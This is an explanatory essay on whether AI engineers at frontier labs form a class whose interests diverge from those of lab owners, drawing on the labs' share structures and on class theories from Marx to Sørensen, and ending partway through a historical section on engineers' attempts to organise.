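# Do AI engineers form a class whose interests diverge from those of lab owners?

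## Who builds frontier AI and who owns the companies

A frontier lab is a company, or a division of one, that builds the most capable general-purpose AI models. Four of the largest are OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT; Anthropic, which makes Claude; Google DeepMind, which builds Gemini and belongs to Google's parent company, Alphabet; and the AI group at Meta, which owns Facebook. The AI engineers are the few thousand research scientists, research engineers and other technical staff who build these labs' models. The owners are the founders, investors, parent companies and controlling shareholders who hold the deciding votes or the largest financial stakes.

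*Researchers United?*, an early 2025 Brookings commentary by a venture capitalist with more than a decade of AI investments, argues that power lies with the people who build the models rather than with the owners and chief executives on whom public debate tends to focus. Labs cannot easily replace these people, who have pushed back against military contracts, written open letters and once forced a board to reinstate the chief executive it had fired. The commentary also assumes that staff often care about different things from the leadership. Whether that is right depends partly on who the staff are, what they own and who can overrule them.

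### The people who work at a lab

Research scientists look for better ways to build and train models. A scientist might suspect that a different way of rewarding a model will improve its mathematics, test the idea by training a small model, and then argue for including the change in the next large training run. Research engineers write and run the software for these large runs. Each run spreads one calculation over tens of thousands of chips, and the engineers have to keep it going when some of them fail. The two jobs overlap, and OpenAI and Anthropic give many people in both the same title, "member of technical staff".

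Product engineers turn trained models into products such as chat applications and coding tools, work that is closer to ordinary software development. Safety staff test models for dangerous abilities, study whether they do what their developers intend, and try to work out what happens inside them. Many are trained and paid as research scientists or research engineers, so "safety" describes their subject more than their rank. Managers hire, set research priorities and decide who gets to use the chips, which is a large power at a frontier lab. Many managers still do technical work. The labs also have sales, legal, finance and policy departments, like any big company.

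Data workers also do essential work, but most are not employed by the labs. They write example answers, rank model outputs and label images or disturbing text to train models. Labs usually hire them through contracting firms, which pay by the hour or the task. The work ranges from low-wage annotation in Kenya or the Philippines to specialist questions for doctors and lawyers. Data workers do not normally receive shares in the lab. In this report, they are called contractors, and the term "AI engineers" does not include them.

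Among frontier labs, Anthropic's headcount is the easiest to establish. It had about 5,300 employees on 30 September 2026, up from roughly 940 at the end of 2024, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reached 5,300 Employees as Revenue per Employee Topped $6.6 Million* (2026), which draws on the company's registration filing. The total covers every job, so the number of AI engineers is smaller. Because of this growth, at least four in five employees had been there for less than two years. Any account of what a frontier lab's staff believe or want has to consider that most of them are new.

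Staff at the other labs are harder to count. OpenAI and Google DeepMind each employ several thousand people. Alphabet and Meta report headcounts only for the whole company, about 190,000 and 78,000 in the autumn of 2025, and most of those employees are not involved in training models. Meta's AI group had roughly 3,000 members after the company cut about 600 jobs from it in October 2025.

The number of people who can advance the frontier is smaller than these totals. The Brookings commentary repeats a guess by one accomplished but unnamed technologist that perhaps 100 people in the world knew how to make a state-of-the-art model, and acknowledges that the number had already grown by early 2025. The guess still points to a real unevenness among employees. A lab may depend heavily on a few dozen people while treating several thousand others as good but replaceable, and the two groups may differ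 in power and interests.

Labs also need computing infrastructure as well as people. EconoTimes reports that Anthropic spent $3.15 billion on personnel and $8.95 billion on computing and infrastructure in the first half of 2026. An engineer who resigns takes skill and knowledge with them, but the company keeps the chips and the contracts for chips.

### Claims on profit and control rights

An ordinary share in a company gives its owner a claim on profits and a vote. The claim on profits is a right to any dividends the company pays and to whatever the share sells for. The vote is a control right, which gives the shareholder some power over what the company does. Shareholders use their votes mainly to elect a board of directors, which appoints and dismisses the chief executive and approves the largest decisions. The chief executive and other managers direct everyone else.

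Companies can separate voting power from the claim on profits by issuing different classes of shares. Suppose a founder owns 10 of a company's 100 shares. If every share carries one vote, the founder has 10% of the votes and a claim to 10% of the profits. If the founder's shares carry ten votes each, the founder still has a claim to 10% of the profits but now has 100 votes against 90 for everyone else combined, enough to win every election.

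Having more than one class of stock used to be fairly unusual. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, cites data from the finance professor Jay Ritter showing that 41% of the companies that went public in the United States in 2025 had more than one class, against about 10% over the previous four and a half decades. All four labs separate profit from control in some way. This matters a good deal for AI engineers because a researcher can own very valuable shares and still have no say, as a shareholder, in what the company builds.

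### Meta, Alphabet and OpenAI

Meta is close to the worked example above. Mark Zuckerberg, its founder and chief executive, owns less than 15% of the shares but controls more than half of the votes, because founder shares carry ten votes each. Employees receive shares with one vote each, so Zuckerberg can outvote all of them and every outside investor combined.

Google bought DeepMind in 2014, and the lab, now called Google DeepMind, is a division of Alphabet with no shareholders of its own. Alphabet's shares carry one vote, ten votes or none. Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, hold most of the ten-vote shares and together have a little over half of all votes. The shares Alphabet grants its staff carry no votes. A DeepMind researcher therefore has a claim on the profits of all of Alphabet, most of which still come from advertising, but no formal control over Alphabet or the lab.

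OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit and later added a for-profit arm to raise money. In October 2025 it turned that arm into a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside returns to shareholders. The nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, kept the power to appoint and remove the company's directors. OpenAI said at the time that the foundation held about 26% of the company, Microsoft roughly 27%, and current and former employees and other investors the remaining 47%. New shares sold since then dilute existing stakes, so these figures are only a starting point for estimating current ownership.

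Microsoft thus held the largest single stake at that point, while the foundation had the right to choose the board. Microsoft's influence came more from its contracts with OpenAI, which covered computing and the use of OpenAI's models. Staff held part of the 47% but had no right to elect a director. The foundation's independence from the company is open to question, since nearly the same people sat on both boards at the outset.

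### Anthropic

Anthropic has the most elaborate arrangement of the four, and since autumn 2026 it has been one of the best documented. It listed on Nasdaq on 19 November 2026, selling shares at $83 each and raising $81.3 billion, the largest initial public offering in history according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). Like OpenAI's operating company, Anthropic is a public benefit corporation. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which a company must file before selling shares to the American public, sets out five classes of stock.

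| Class | Holders | Claim on profits | Votes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | Public investors, co-founders and other ordinary shareholders | Yes | One per share, but never more than 49.9% in total |
| N | Mainly business partners, including Amazon and Google | Same as Class A | None, except where the law requires them |
| F (one share) | A company belonging to the seven co-founders | None | 50.1% on most matters |
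| T (one share) | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | None | Elects and removes a majority of the board |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | None | Certain limited matters only |

The Class F share gives the co-founders the deciding vote on almost everything shareholders decide, including the election of the directors the trust does not choose. Issuing more stock cannot dilute that vote. The co-founders' claim on profits is much smaller. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic IPO* (2026) puts it at 12.6% of the equity, a figure that comes from a social media post but is consistent with the roughly 240 million shares apiece that Lichtenberg reports from the filing. Each co-founder has pledged to give away 80% of that equity, which they could do without losing control. Lichtenberg reports that a co-founder can give away as much as 98% of their shares and still have a say over the deciding vote.

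The co-founders' control could weaken in two ways. If most of them cannot agree on how to vote the Class F share, its votes are split in the same proportions as the Class A holders' votes. The share also disappears once fewer than three of the seven have remained in the holding company for 90 days.

The Long-Term Benefit Trust is the other centre of control. Anthropic intends it as an independent body of "financially disinterested trustees" who help the company balance profit against its public purpose. Their pay includes no shares. They choose most of the directors through the Class T share, which has no expiry date. Anthropic said the trust itself appointed the former Federal Reserve chairman Ben Bernanke as a trustee in 2026. The other trustees in October 2026 were the head of a global health organisation, the head of a national security think tank and a Harvard physicist, with one seat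 empty. None of the four came from AI engineering. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who read the filing closely, thinks the trust looks like a body for good corporate governance rather than AI safety, and expects it to run the company once enough founders have left (Mowshowitz 2026, *Anthropic Files Its S-1*).

Popular AI (2026) points out in *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* that the co-founders' power and the trust's power should not be added together like shares of one vote. The co-founders decide general shareholder questions, while the trust picks most of the directors, who oversee management. The trustees have no authority over strategy or daily operations. If they objected to how Anthropic was training a model, they could advise, or they could change the directors and wait for the new board to act, while executives and staff continued to decide how to build the model.

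Class E shares are unusual because they give employees votes simply for working at the company. *Anthropic seeks 50.1% voting control for co-founders ahead of IPO* (2026), a Reuters story carried by Business Standard in September, relayed a report that these shares would act as tie-breakers on some corporate issues. The later filing limits them to certain matters. On Mowshowitz's reading, the founders and employees can together overrule the trust. Neither Alphabet nor Meta offers its staff a control right like this. The right is narrow, though, because it lets employees side with the founders against the trust but does little for employees who disagree with the founders. Staff also own ordinary shares and could sell 10% of them on the first day of trading, according to *‘An important barometer for investors’ AI appetite’* (Dina, 2026).

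Amazon and Google, by contrast, have a great deal of money at stake but no ordinary vote. The filing projected stakes of 14.7% for Amazon and 13.7% for Google after the offering, each larger than the seven co-founders' combined stake. Amazon also holds loans to Anthropic that it can exchange for stock. Exchanging them all would raise its stake to 23.8%, as calculated in Technopolis News' *Amazon and Google to hold nearly 30% of Anthropic after IPO* (2026). At the offer price, the two companies' holdings were worth over $300 billion, according to Lichtenberg's *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today’s IPO* (2026).

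Amazon and Google have no vote at Anthropic, but they can still influence it because they rent it chips and resell its models. Sales through cloud companies' marketplaces brought in about 44% of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Projects Amazon at 14.7%, Google at 13.7%* (2026). Engineers may also have influence without votes, so a table of voting rights cannot settle how much power they have.

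### Class, interest and power

The line between engineers and owners is also less clear than the share classes suggest. Anthropic's co-founders include working researchers who left OpenAI, and the Brookings commentary calls the line between worker and owner at AI labs "more of a gradient". A new research engineer with a small grant of shares, a senior scientist whose shares are worth a fortune and a co-founder who holds part of the controlling vote may all work on the same model at the same time.

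A class is a group of people who share a position in economic relations, which depends on what they own, control and must sell to live. An interest is whatever would make a person better off given their position, whether or not they want it. An engineer might have an interest in higher pay but care more about something else.

Leverage is the ability to harm the other side's interests by withholding work, leaving or speaking out. The economist Albert Hirschman called two responses to an organisation one objects to "exit" and "voice". Exit means leaving, as Anthropic's founders left OpenAI. Voice means staying and trying to change the organisation, for instance by signing a letter to the board.

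The first question is whether AI engineers form a class or are well-paid people with similar jobs but quite different stakes. The second is whether their interests diverge from the owners' when a lab decides what to build and how fast.

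## What makes a group a class, and whether AI engineers qualify

Sociologists disagree on what a class is. This rarely matters for a miner or a landlord, because the miner is a worker and the landlord an owner under almost any definition. But an AI engineer may have a salary, a scarce skill and some shares, so the engineer's class depends on which of these the definition is based on.

Four people at an imaginary frontier lab make the differences easier to follow:

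- a founder who still writes code and holds part of the controlling vote
- a researcher with no part in that vote but with $20 million in vested shares, which the researcher can keep even after leaving
- a new hire with a salary and only unvested shares, which the company takes back if the new hire leaves too soon
- a contractor who rates model answers for an outside firm at an hourly rate

### Marx and the ownership of production

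Karl Marx divided people in capitalist societies mainly by whether they own the means of production, the equipment and materials needed to make things. Capitalists own them and hire workers, who own none and must sell their ability to work. The petty bourgeoisie, between these two classes, are shopkeepers and craftsmen who own small businesses and do the work themselves.

Marx never gave a systematic definition of class, and the one chapter of *Capital* on the subject breaks off after two pages, as the American sociologist Erik Olin Wright (1978) notes in *Varieties of Marxist Conceptions of Class Structure*. Wright finds that the Marxists who tried to complete his account agree in defining a class by its relation to other classes, rather than by rank or income. They also look for that relation in how people produce things rather than in what their goods or labour sell for in a market.

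At a frontier lab, the means of production are mostly chips, training data and model weights. The weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone with a copy and enough chips can run the model. An engineer can write code on a laptop but cannot train a frontier model on one, so needs the lab's equipment much as a mill worker needed the mill's looms.

In *Foundations of a Neo-Marxist Class Analysis* (Wright, 2004), owning equipment is not enough to make someone a capitalist. A capitalist also puts the equipment to work, hires people to run it, directs the process and takes the profits. Wright adds that ownership is a bundle of rights that can be split among different people. A lab that rents chips from Amazon or Google has the right to use them for a time, while the cloud company keeps the right to sell them. An engineer with ordinary shares has a claim on profits but no right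 to take the model weights.

The founder is a capitalist on this definition, even though he or she writes code. The new hire and the contractor are workers, despite the large gap in their pay. The researcher with $20 million is harder to place. Wright reports a test from Francesca Freedman, a Marxist writer of the 1970s. She held that workers can make a living only by working for someone else, while owners of capital need not work. She counted middle managers as workers because their pay would not buy enough stock to change their position. If the researcher sold the shares and earned 4% a year on the proceeds, the income would be $800,000 a year before tax. By Freedman's test the researcher has become a capitalist, even if the job is the same as before.

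Anthony Cutler, Barry Hindess, Paul Hirst and Athar Hussain, by contrast, counted every employee of a capitalist company as a worker, including its president, because the company can fire its president, whereas a capitalist can only go bankrupt. On this view, the capitalist is usually the corporation itself. Wright objects that the people who fire top executives are other directors and executives, in bodies where the top executives themselves take part. His objection is convincing for frontier labs. Anthropic's co-founders, for example, have the deciding vote on some of the directors who oversee them, a protection that ordinary engineers lack.

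### Weber and chances in the market

In *Class, Status, Party*, the German sociologist Max Weber wrote that class situation is "ultimately 'market situation.'" He held that people belong to the same class when they share a specific cause of their life chances, meaning the living conditions and experiences they can expect. That cause must be economic, such as what they own or how they can earn an income, and it must work through a market for goods or labour.

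Weber's first division was still between people with property and people without it. People who have only their labour to sell must sell it to live, so they can't wait for a good price as owners can. Weber then divided owners by the kind of property they have and everyone else by the kind of service they sell. This second division gives AI engineers their best claim to be a class of their own, because several rich companies bid for the same unusual skill, and its price has a large effect on what a research scientist can expect from life.

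The new hire fits this description well. The contractor sells a different service, usually one that labs can buy from many other people, and so belongs to a different class. A doctor who checks medical answers for a lab is somewhere in between. The founder belongs with the entrepreneurs. The researcher sells the same service as the new hire but could stop working and become a rentier, Weber's word for someone who lives on the returns from property. Because Weber put property first, the researcher's $20 million probably matters more to their class position than the job they share with the new hire.

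People in the same class situation may still pursue different interests. Weber observed that a worker's choices can depend on how qualified they are and whether a trade union looks promising. The few researchers who are hardest for a lab to replace may do best by bargaining alone, while thousands of their colleagues might gain more from bargaining together.

Weber also separated class from status. Members of a status group share a level of social esteem and an expected way of life, but some may own property and others none. Weber's example was the American gentlemen's club, where even the richest "chief" had to treat his clerk as an equal at billiards. The shared title "member of technical staff" may have a similar effect at a lab. AI engineers could feel strongly that they belong together and still have quite different class positions.

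### Wright's three dimensions

Wright spent much of his career studying people who don't fit a simple division into owners and workers. *An Agenda for Class Analysis* (2019), an essay in the journal *Catalyst*, says his main contribution was to treat class as multidimensional, with property, authority and skills as separate assets. A person can have a lot of one and little of another. For example, a senior scientist might have great skill, a modest shareholding and no subordinates.

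Wright's scheme from the 1970s instead classified people by their control over investment, the physical means of production, and other people's labour. Capitalists have all three kinds of control and workers have none. People with a mixture are in what Wright called contradictory class locations, where they share some but not all of their interests with each of two classes. Managers stand between capitalists and workers because they direct staff and equipment but do not decide where the company invests. "Semi-autonomous employees" stand between workers and the petty bourgeoisie because they sell their labour but largely decide how to do it.

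The clearest example of a semi-autonomous employee in Wright's *Class Structure and Occupation* (1977) is an assistant professor at an elite university, who chooses what to research but does not run the university. A research scientist at a lab, who chooses which small experiments to try, is in a similar position. Wright graded control as full, partial, minimal or none, and these grades could be applied to control over a lab's chips. A manager who divides the chips among several teams has partial control over the means of production. A scientist who decides how to use one team's share has minimal control. Neither decides whether the company will spend its next billion dollars on chips. A contractor who follows a rating guide has no control in any of Wright's three senses.

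Wright was not sure how to define autonomy. He asked whether specialised knowledge amounts to control, and whether autonomy requires a say in what people produce as well as how they produce it. The second question matters for AI engineers because most of their freedom concerns how to build a model. Staff who objected to military contracts were asking for a say in what the models are used for.

Wright also distinguished occupation from class. An occupation is a set of technical tasks, which people can do as employees, as managers or in their own businesses. He tested this with a 1969 survey of 1,533 working Americans. Nearly 39% of the technicians came out as working class, 45% as managers or supervisors and 13% as semi-autonomous. The measure was crude, since it put almost anyone who supervised somebody in the managerial group. Still, the results show that one job title can cover a range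 of class positions, and the range for "AI engineer" is at least as wide.

### Sørensen and the rent on scarce assets

The Harvard sociologist Aage Sørensen thought that Marx had been right to look for conflicts over property but had relied on a bad theory of value. In *Toward a Sounder Basis for Class Analysis* (2000), Sørensen offered two definitions. The first concerns life conditions and depends on a person's total wealth:

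wᵢ = Σⱼ cᵢⱼ vⱼ

Here vⱼ is everything asset j will return over its lifetime, cᵢⱼ is how far person i controls that asset, and wᵢ is the person's wealth across all assets. Skills count as assets, so the founder and the researcher are very wealthy, the new hire is well off because of expected future pay, and the contractor usually has much less.

The second definition concerns exploitation and counts only assets that earn a rent. A rent is the difference between what an asset actually returns and what it would return under full competition:

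r = v(actual) − v(competitive)

Suppose a competitive market would pay a researcher $500,000 a year and a lab pays $2 million. The $1.5 million difference is rent. The lab would be better off if such researchers were no longer scarce, and the researcher would be worse off. Sørensen called such interests antagonistic, because one side's gain keeps the other from having the same advantage. This definition explains more directly than the others how engineers and owners could come into conflict.

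High pay alone does not prove that an engineer earns a rent, since some of it may only repay years of training. Sørensen named three sources of rent. A licence or a union can limit supply, but AI engineers need no licence and few belong to a union. Rare natural ability can earn a rent, as it does for tall basketball players. The last source is a combination of assets that are worth more together than apart. In an example Sørensen took from the economist Alfred Marshall, a mill and a stream have different owners, and the stream has only one good site for a mill. No formula determines how the owners should split the extra income, so they have to bargain. A researcher who knows a lab's training system and the lab that owns it are in much the same situation.

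Sørensen argued that the rent also has to last for a class to form, and that competition usually removes the temporary rents found in capitalist economies. The pool of people who can build a state-of-the-art model has already grown, which suggests that part of the engineers' advantage is temporary. But the researcher would still have $20 million if the skill became common, and would then be rich mainly through owning capital.

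The new hire's position is less secure. Sørensen described pay schemes that give employees less than the market rate at first and more later, which keeps them at the firm but may leave them no better off over their careers. Such schemes also give employers a reason to dismiss people just as the larger payments come due. Unvested shares can have similar effects.

In a published reply, *Class, Exploitation, and Economic Rents*, Wright objected that under that theory, capitalism with perfect competition would have no classes, and low-paid workers would become exploiters if their union won them a raise. He proposed three conditions for exploitation instead. The exploiters' gain must depend on the exploited group being worse off and on shutting that group out of productive resources, and the exploiters must take the fruits of the exploited group's labour.

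Wright therefore saw high wages mostly as a way for employees to reduce their own exploitation, and said such well-paid employees were in "privileged appropriation locations". His conditions also apply to contractors, since owners depend on their ratings and examples to train models. Any engineer with shares receives a little of the resulting profit. An owner can thus exploit a senior researcher's labour while that researcher, as a shareholder, gains from the contractors' labour.

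### Where salaried experts belong

Marxists were arguing about salaried engineers long before frontier labs existed. Barbara and John Ehrenreich recount that in the early 1960s the French writers Serge Mallet and André Gorz described these engineers as part of a "new working class" (Ehrenreich and Ehrenreich, *The professional-managerial class*, 1976). Gorz argued that engineers and researchers were discovering that they were wage earners like any others. They wanted to do original, long-range research, while their employers wanted work that would soon make money. An AI researcher whose chips are reassigned to a product launch would probably recognise the complaint.

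The political theorist Nicos Poulantzas put educated employees in a "new petty bourgeoisie", together with other wage earners in banks, shops and government whose work Marxists considered unproductive. He thought Marxist theory ruled out capitalism creating a new class as it developed. The Ehrenreichs called this dogmatic, and the category seems too broad to explain much about AI engineers, since it would also include bank clerks.

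The writer Judah Hill put experts in the petty bourgeoisie for a different reason, arguing that intellectuals "own" their knowledge much as a shopkeeper owns a shop. Wright replied that nobody can seize a skill, borrow against it or sell it, since a skilled person can sell only their work. Wright's argument is strong in the case of the new hire, whose knowledge of how to train large models is of little use without someone else's chips.

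The Ehrenreichs proposed a separate professional-managerial class of salaried mental workers who do not own the means of production and whose main function is to maintain capitalist culture and class relations. Teachers and advertising writers do this fairly openly. The Ehrenreichs argued that engineers do it in a hidden way, through production, because companies design technology partly to control the people who use it. They estimated that the class made up 20 to 25% of the American population, or about 50 million people.

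By then, Gorz no longer thought that technical experts belonged with production workers. He proposed three questions for deciding where they belong, and the answers to all three are mixed for AI work.

Gorz asked first whether production itself requires the work, or whether the work serves the owners' wish to control production from above. A research engineer who restarts a failed training run does work that production requires. A manager who ranks teams and divides the chips among them does some of both kinds of work.

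Gorz then asked whether the work aims at the most efficient technology or puts keeping workers disciplined and divided first. Much of the work inside a lab aims at efficiency. But an engineer might also write the software that splits rating work into small tasks, scores each contractor's accuracy and drops the slowest. Gorz called this "social technology". Customers may also use a finished model to monitor their staff or cut jobs, whatever its engineers intended.

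The remaining question is whether technical needs or social divisions decide what counts as a skill. Writing training code and judging a model's medical answers can both be necessary for a good model, and both can take years of education. Yet a lab may give the person who writes the code shares and the title "member of technical staff", while hiring the person who judges the answers by the hour through an outside firm. Scarcity explains some of this difference in treatment, but technical necessity does not explain all of it.

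The Ehrenreichs also set two conditions for a class. Its members must have a common relation to the economic foundations of society and a shared social and cultural life, including similar education, family networks, habits and beliefs. They defined the first condition by the actual relations between groups of people, such as who controls access to the means of production, rather than by legal ownership alone.

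AI engineers meet the cultural condition better than the economic one. Many have similar degrees, read the same papers and have former colleagues at rival labs. Their economic relation to the lab varies much more, from new hires who need their next pay cheque to researchers who could do without it. The Ehrenreichs thought that class appears most clearly at the level of a whole society. On that view, a few thousand people at a handful of companies would be a very small part of the professional-managerial class rather than a class of their own.

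Other writers doubted that professionals and managers form a single class. Albert and Hahnel (1979) argued that some belong to a new class of "coordinators", while many others fall between the coordinators and the workers. In an AI lab, a manager who allocates chips looks like a coordinator, while a new hire looks more like someone in between. In *The Politics of the PMC*, the sociologist Vivek Chibber treats the professional-managerial class (PMC) as a heterogeneous layer within capitalism rather than a distinct class, though he grants that the term captures something real.

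The Ehrenreichs later came to think the class they had identified was breaking up. *Death of a Yuppie Dream*, by Ehrenreich and Ehrenreich, describes managers at the top whose pay had turned them into corporate owners, and graduates at the bottom in part-time teaching jobs. Frontier labs have a similar split between researchers and some of the highly educated people paid by the hour to rate models' answers.

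### Verdicts on the four cases

| Definition | Founder who writes code | Researcher with $20 million | New hire | Contractor |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Marx | Capitalist | Disputed: a worker by job, a capitalist by Freedman's test | Worker | Worker |
| Weber | Entrepreneur | Closer to a rentier than to other engineers | Seller of a scarce skill | Seller of a more common service |
| Wright | Capitalist | Contradictory location | Contradictory location, nearer to workers | Worker |
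| Sørensen (rents) | Holds assets that can earn rents | Earns a rent that may not last | Expects a rent but could lose it | Little or no rent |
| Ehrenreichs | Ruling class | Upper edge of the professional-managerial class | Professional-managerial class | Working class if the task is routine |

The definitions largely agree about the founder and the contractor but disagree about the two employees in the middle, largely because of the shares. Freedman asked whether a person needs to work, so having $20 million is decisive. For Wright, class depends on what a person controls, so the same money matters much less if it comes without a say in how the lab invests. By his definition, an engineer at Alphabet or Meta, where staff shares bring no control, could become extremely rich and still be an employee who takes orders.

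The theorists also disagree about skill. Weber and Sørensen treated a scarce skill as something like property because it earns its holder more money. In the 1970s, Wright argued that skill changes a person's class only if it also brings real control at work, and that many highly qualified people lose that control once they take a job.

Weber's definition comes closest to making AI engineers a class of their own, if it leaves out those who have become rich. Wright's idea of a contradictory class location is more useful for understanding their conflict with owners, because it explains how an engineer can want the share price to rise and also resent having no say over what makes the shares so valuable. But Wright admitted that the boundaries of these positions are somewhat arbitrary, and a theory in which people may side with either class can fit almost anything they do. It is testable only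 if it also predicts which engineers will take which side. It should predict, for example, that managers with large budgets will side with owners more often than new hires do.

### Sharing a position and acting together

People can share a class position without knowing or caring about it. Marxists call such a group a class in itself. It becomes a class for itself when its members know they have common interests and act on them. *Why Class Matters as Much as Ever* (Chibber 2025) discusses this distinction. Theorists disagree about whether the definition of a class should include this awareness and action. Albert and Hahnel would call a group a class only if its members were at least potentially capable of both. Weber did not require this, and thought that treating classes as communities led to confusion.

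Weber thought that very unequal life chances are not enough to make people in the same position act. They also have to see plainly that their situation results from the distribution of property or the way the economy works, rather than accept it as a fact of life. Sørensen added that both the group's membership and its interests must be stable. Neither is very stable at frontier labs. Most of Anthropic's staff are new, and a successful engineer can become an owner by leaving to found a company.

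AI engineers act as a class when they pursue something they want because of their position as engineers, such as more control over their own work. They have acted together, for instance by signing open letters, but not necessarily as a class. Staff who oppose a weapons contract may be following a moral conviction that will cost them money, and those who demand the return of a dismissed chief executive may be protecting the value of their shares, which investors also want to protect.

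Weber also noticed that workers usually directed their anger at the manufacturer they bargained with rather than at the shareholders and bankers who received much of the profit. At Anthropic, an engineer who objects to a decision will probably take it to a manager or a co-founder who also trained as a researcher. Amazon and Google have more money at stake than the co-founders, but most engineers never have to argue with either company.

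## Predictions that technical experts would turn against owners or replace them

Between 1919 and 1979, several American writers argued that engineers, managers or intellectuals would take power from the owners of industry. They disagreed about which group would take over and how, but most started from the observation that production had become too complicated for owners to run themselves. The Brookings commentary on AI researchers starts from a similar observation. Owners of industry kept control anyway, for reasons that apply to frontier labs to varying degrees.

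### Veblen's engineers

The economist Thorstein Veblen made the best-known case in *The Engineers and the Price System* (1921), a collection of magazine essays. The argument has four premises:

1. Modern industry is a single system of interlocking processes, which would stop without the constant attention of engineers.
2. The owners and their bankers no longer understand production, but they still decide how much industry will produce.
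3. They hold output down to keep prices profitable. Veblen cited estimates that engineers with a free hand could raise it to between 3 and 12 times its current level.
4. Engineers are few, think alike and lead the rest of the workforce, so they could organise more easily than ordinary workers.

Veblen concluded that engineers who acted together could end the owners' control whenever they liked.

The last essay of *The Engineers and the Price System* describes a "soviet", or council, of technicians, but Veblen argued in it that owners had nothing to fear for the time being. Later readers often took the idea for a forecast of revolution, with Veblen as its would-be organiser. He wrote that technicians were still "consistently loyal" to the existing order and that absentee ownership was "secure, just yet". He thought a takeover would need a common plan among several thousand technicians, a public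 that understood its purpose, and active support from workers in transport, mining and manufacturing, and he saw none of these. In his account, industrial workers belonged to rival unions that cared mainly about pay, while the public thought of technicians as cranks who needed a businessman to watch them, and technicians saw themselves in much the same way.

The misreading has some basis in an earlier, more heated essay in the book, where Veblen wrote that engineers were becoming "class-conscious" and that financiers kept their position only as long as the engineers put up with it. The two essays are compatible if the power to stop industry is different from the power to run it afterwards. Veblen thought that technicians could halt production by themselves within a few weeks, but that without wider support they could not take control and would cause only a period of hardship.

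### Managers without ownership

The lawyer Adolf Berle and the economist Gardiner Means wrote about executives rather than engineers. In *The Modern Corporation and Private Property* (1932), they argued that a growing company draws capital from more and more investors, until no shareholder owns enough to win a vote. Most shareholders then sign their votes over to people management has picked, so the managers in effect choose the board meant to supervise them. Berle and Means concluded that control was passing to managers who owned very little of the companies they ran.

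In *The Modern Corporation and Private Property* (1932), Adolf Berle and Gardiner Means classified the 200 largest American companies outside finance and judged that managers controlled 44% of them, which held 58% of the group's wealth. They left open whether managers would use this power to enrich themselves or would become neutral administrators who balanced the claims of investors, staff and the public.

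James Burnham, a philosopher who had recently left the Trotskyist movement, turned this separation into a theory of revolution in *The Managerial Revolution* (1941). His premises were that every social group tries to gain power and privilege, that whoever controls the means of production in practice becomes the ruling class, and that managers have this control in complex industries. By managers he meant the people who direct and coordinate production, such as superintendents, administrative engineers and the heads of government bureaus. He concluded that managers would replace capitalists through the state, which would take over industry and leave the managers to run it.

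Burnham treated Nazi Germany and the Soviet Union as advanced examples of rule by managers, and wrongly expected capitalism to collapse and Germany to win the war. The weak step in his argument is from running a factory to owning it, because owners can dismiss their managers as long as the law protects the owners' rights. Veblen had already given this power to "hire and fire" as one reason engineers still took orders. The other reason, which he thought perhaps just as important, was that engineers had always worked as scattered individuals and had never met to decide anything together.

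### Galbraith's technostructure and Gouldner's new class

The economist John Kenneth Galbraith expected specialists to take over company decisions much more quietly. In *The New Industrial State* (1967), he used "technostructure" for everyone whose specialised knowledge goes into a company's decisions, from senior executives down to engineers. Ford sold its first car within months of its founding in 1903, but spent three and a half years preparing the Mustang of 1964. No one person knows enough to decide alone on a project like that, so groups of specialists decide, and a chief executive who overrules them acts on less information than they had.

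Galbraith also argued that power goes to whoever supplies the input that is hardest to get, which had once been land, then capital, and was now organised knowledge. He added that a large company pays for its investments from its own profits, so bankers and shareholders have little occasion to interfere. He concluded that shareholders would keep their legal rights while the technostructure made the decisions. The technostructure would earn enough profit to keep outsiders away and then pursue growth, which brings its members more jobs and promotions. This described many big companies fairly well for a time. But in the 1980s, hostile takeovers and pay in shares and options gave managers strong reasons to look after the share price.

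The sociologist Alvin Gouldner put more weight on how educated people argue. *The Future of Intellectuals and the Rise of the New Class* (1979) describes a class of humanistic intellectuals and technical experts whose property is "cultural capital", or education that brings in an income. They also share what Gouldner called a culture of critical discourse, in which speakers have to justify their claims with arguments and cannot rely on their rank or wealth.

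Gouldner reasoned that people with this training find it hard to accept an order that rests only on ownership, but that owners need their knowledge. When owners block their careers or interfere with their work, the experts become hostile, and over a long period they displace the old moneyed class. Gouldner called them a "flawed universal class" because he thought they would act partly for the common good but also use their knowledge to protect their own privileges. The Polish revolutionary Jan Wacław Machajski had made a harsher version of this charge around 1900, arguing that socialism itself served educated people who wanted to rule.

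Gouldner's theory was poorly timed. *The New Class Reconsidered*, a First Things review of a later book on the new class, points out that theorists had tied the class to the state, and that states were giving way to markets around the world. Gouldner also saw that many technical experts are content to work on technical puzzles when allowed to. This is a large exception to a theory that predicts revolt, and it probably covers many research engineers.

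### The revolt of the American engineers

While Veblen was writing, American engineers were trying to organise. Layton's *Frederick Haynes Newell and the Revolt of the Engineers* follows the attempt through its main leader, Newell, who had founded the federal agency that built dams in the American West and lost his post there in 1914. He thought engineers should plan society much as they planned dams, and wanted them to study human groups as machines "in which the wheels and bearings are men".

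Layton finds a good deal of self-interest behind the idea of a society run on engineering principles, since it seemed obvious to engineers that they would run it. Most of them were employees of companies or governments, but they compared themselves with doctors and lawyers, who told their clients what to do. Newell held that an engineer stopped being a professional when he took orders from an employer, which would have excluded most of the profession.

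Four old national societies stood in the way. Layton describes them as oligarchies of conservative engineers, many of whom had gone into business or become executives. The civil engineers' society gave a vote only to members in charge of works, which excluded most employed civil engineers. Newell tried to bypass these societies with a federation of local ones. Delegates from forty societies attended a conference in 1916, but a year later the old societies announced their own national council and the plan collapsed.

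Newell then turned to the American Association of Engineers, a protest organisation of younger men. There were more engineers than jobs, and employers used the young ones as cheap labour. Older engineers were often the worst offenders. The association's founders had split over whether to form a union, and the side that opposed one had asked prominent engineers for help. Some of them joined partly to steer the young men away from collective bargaining.

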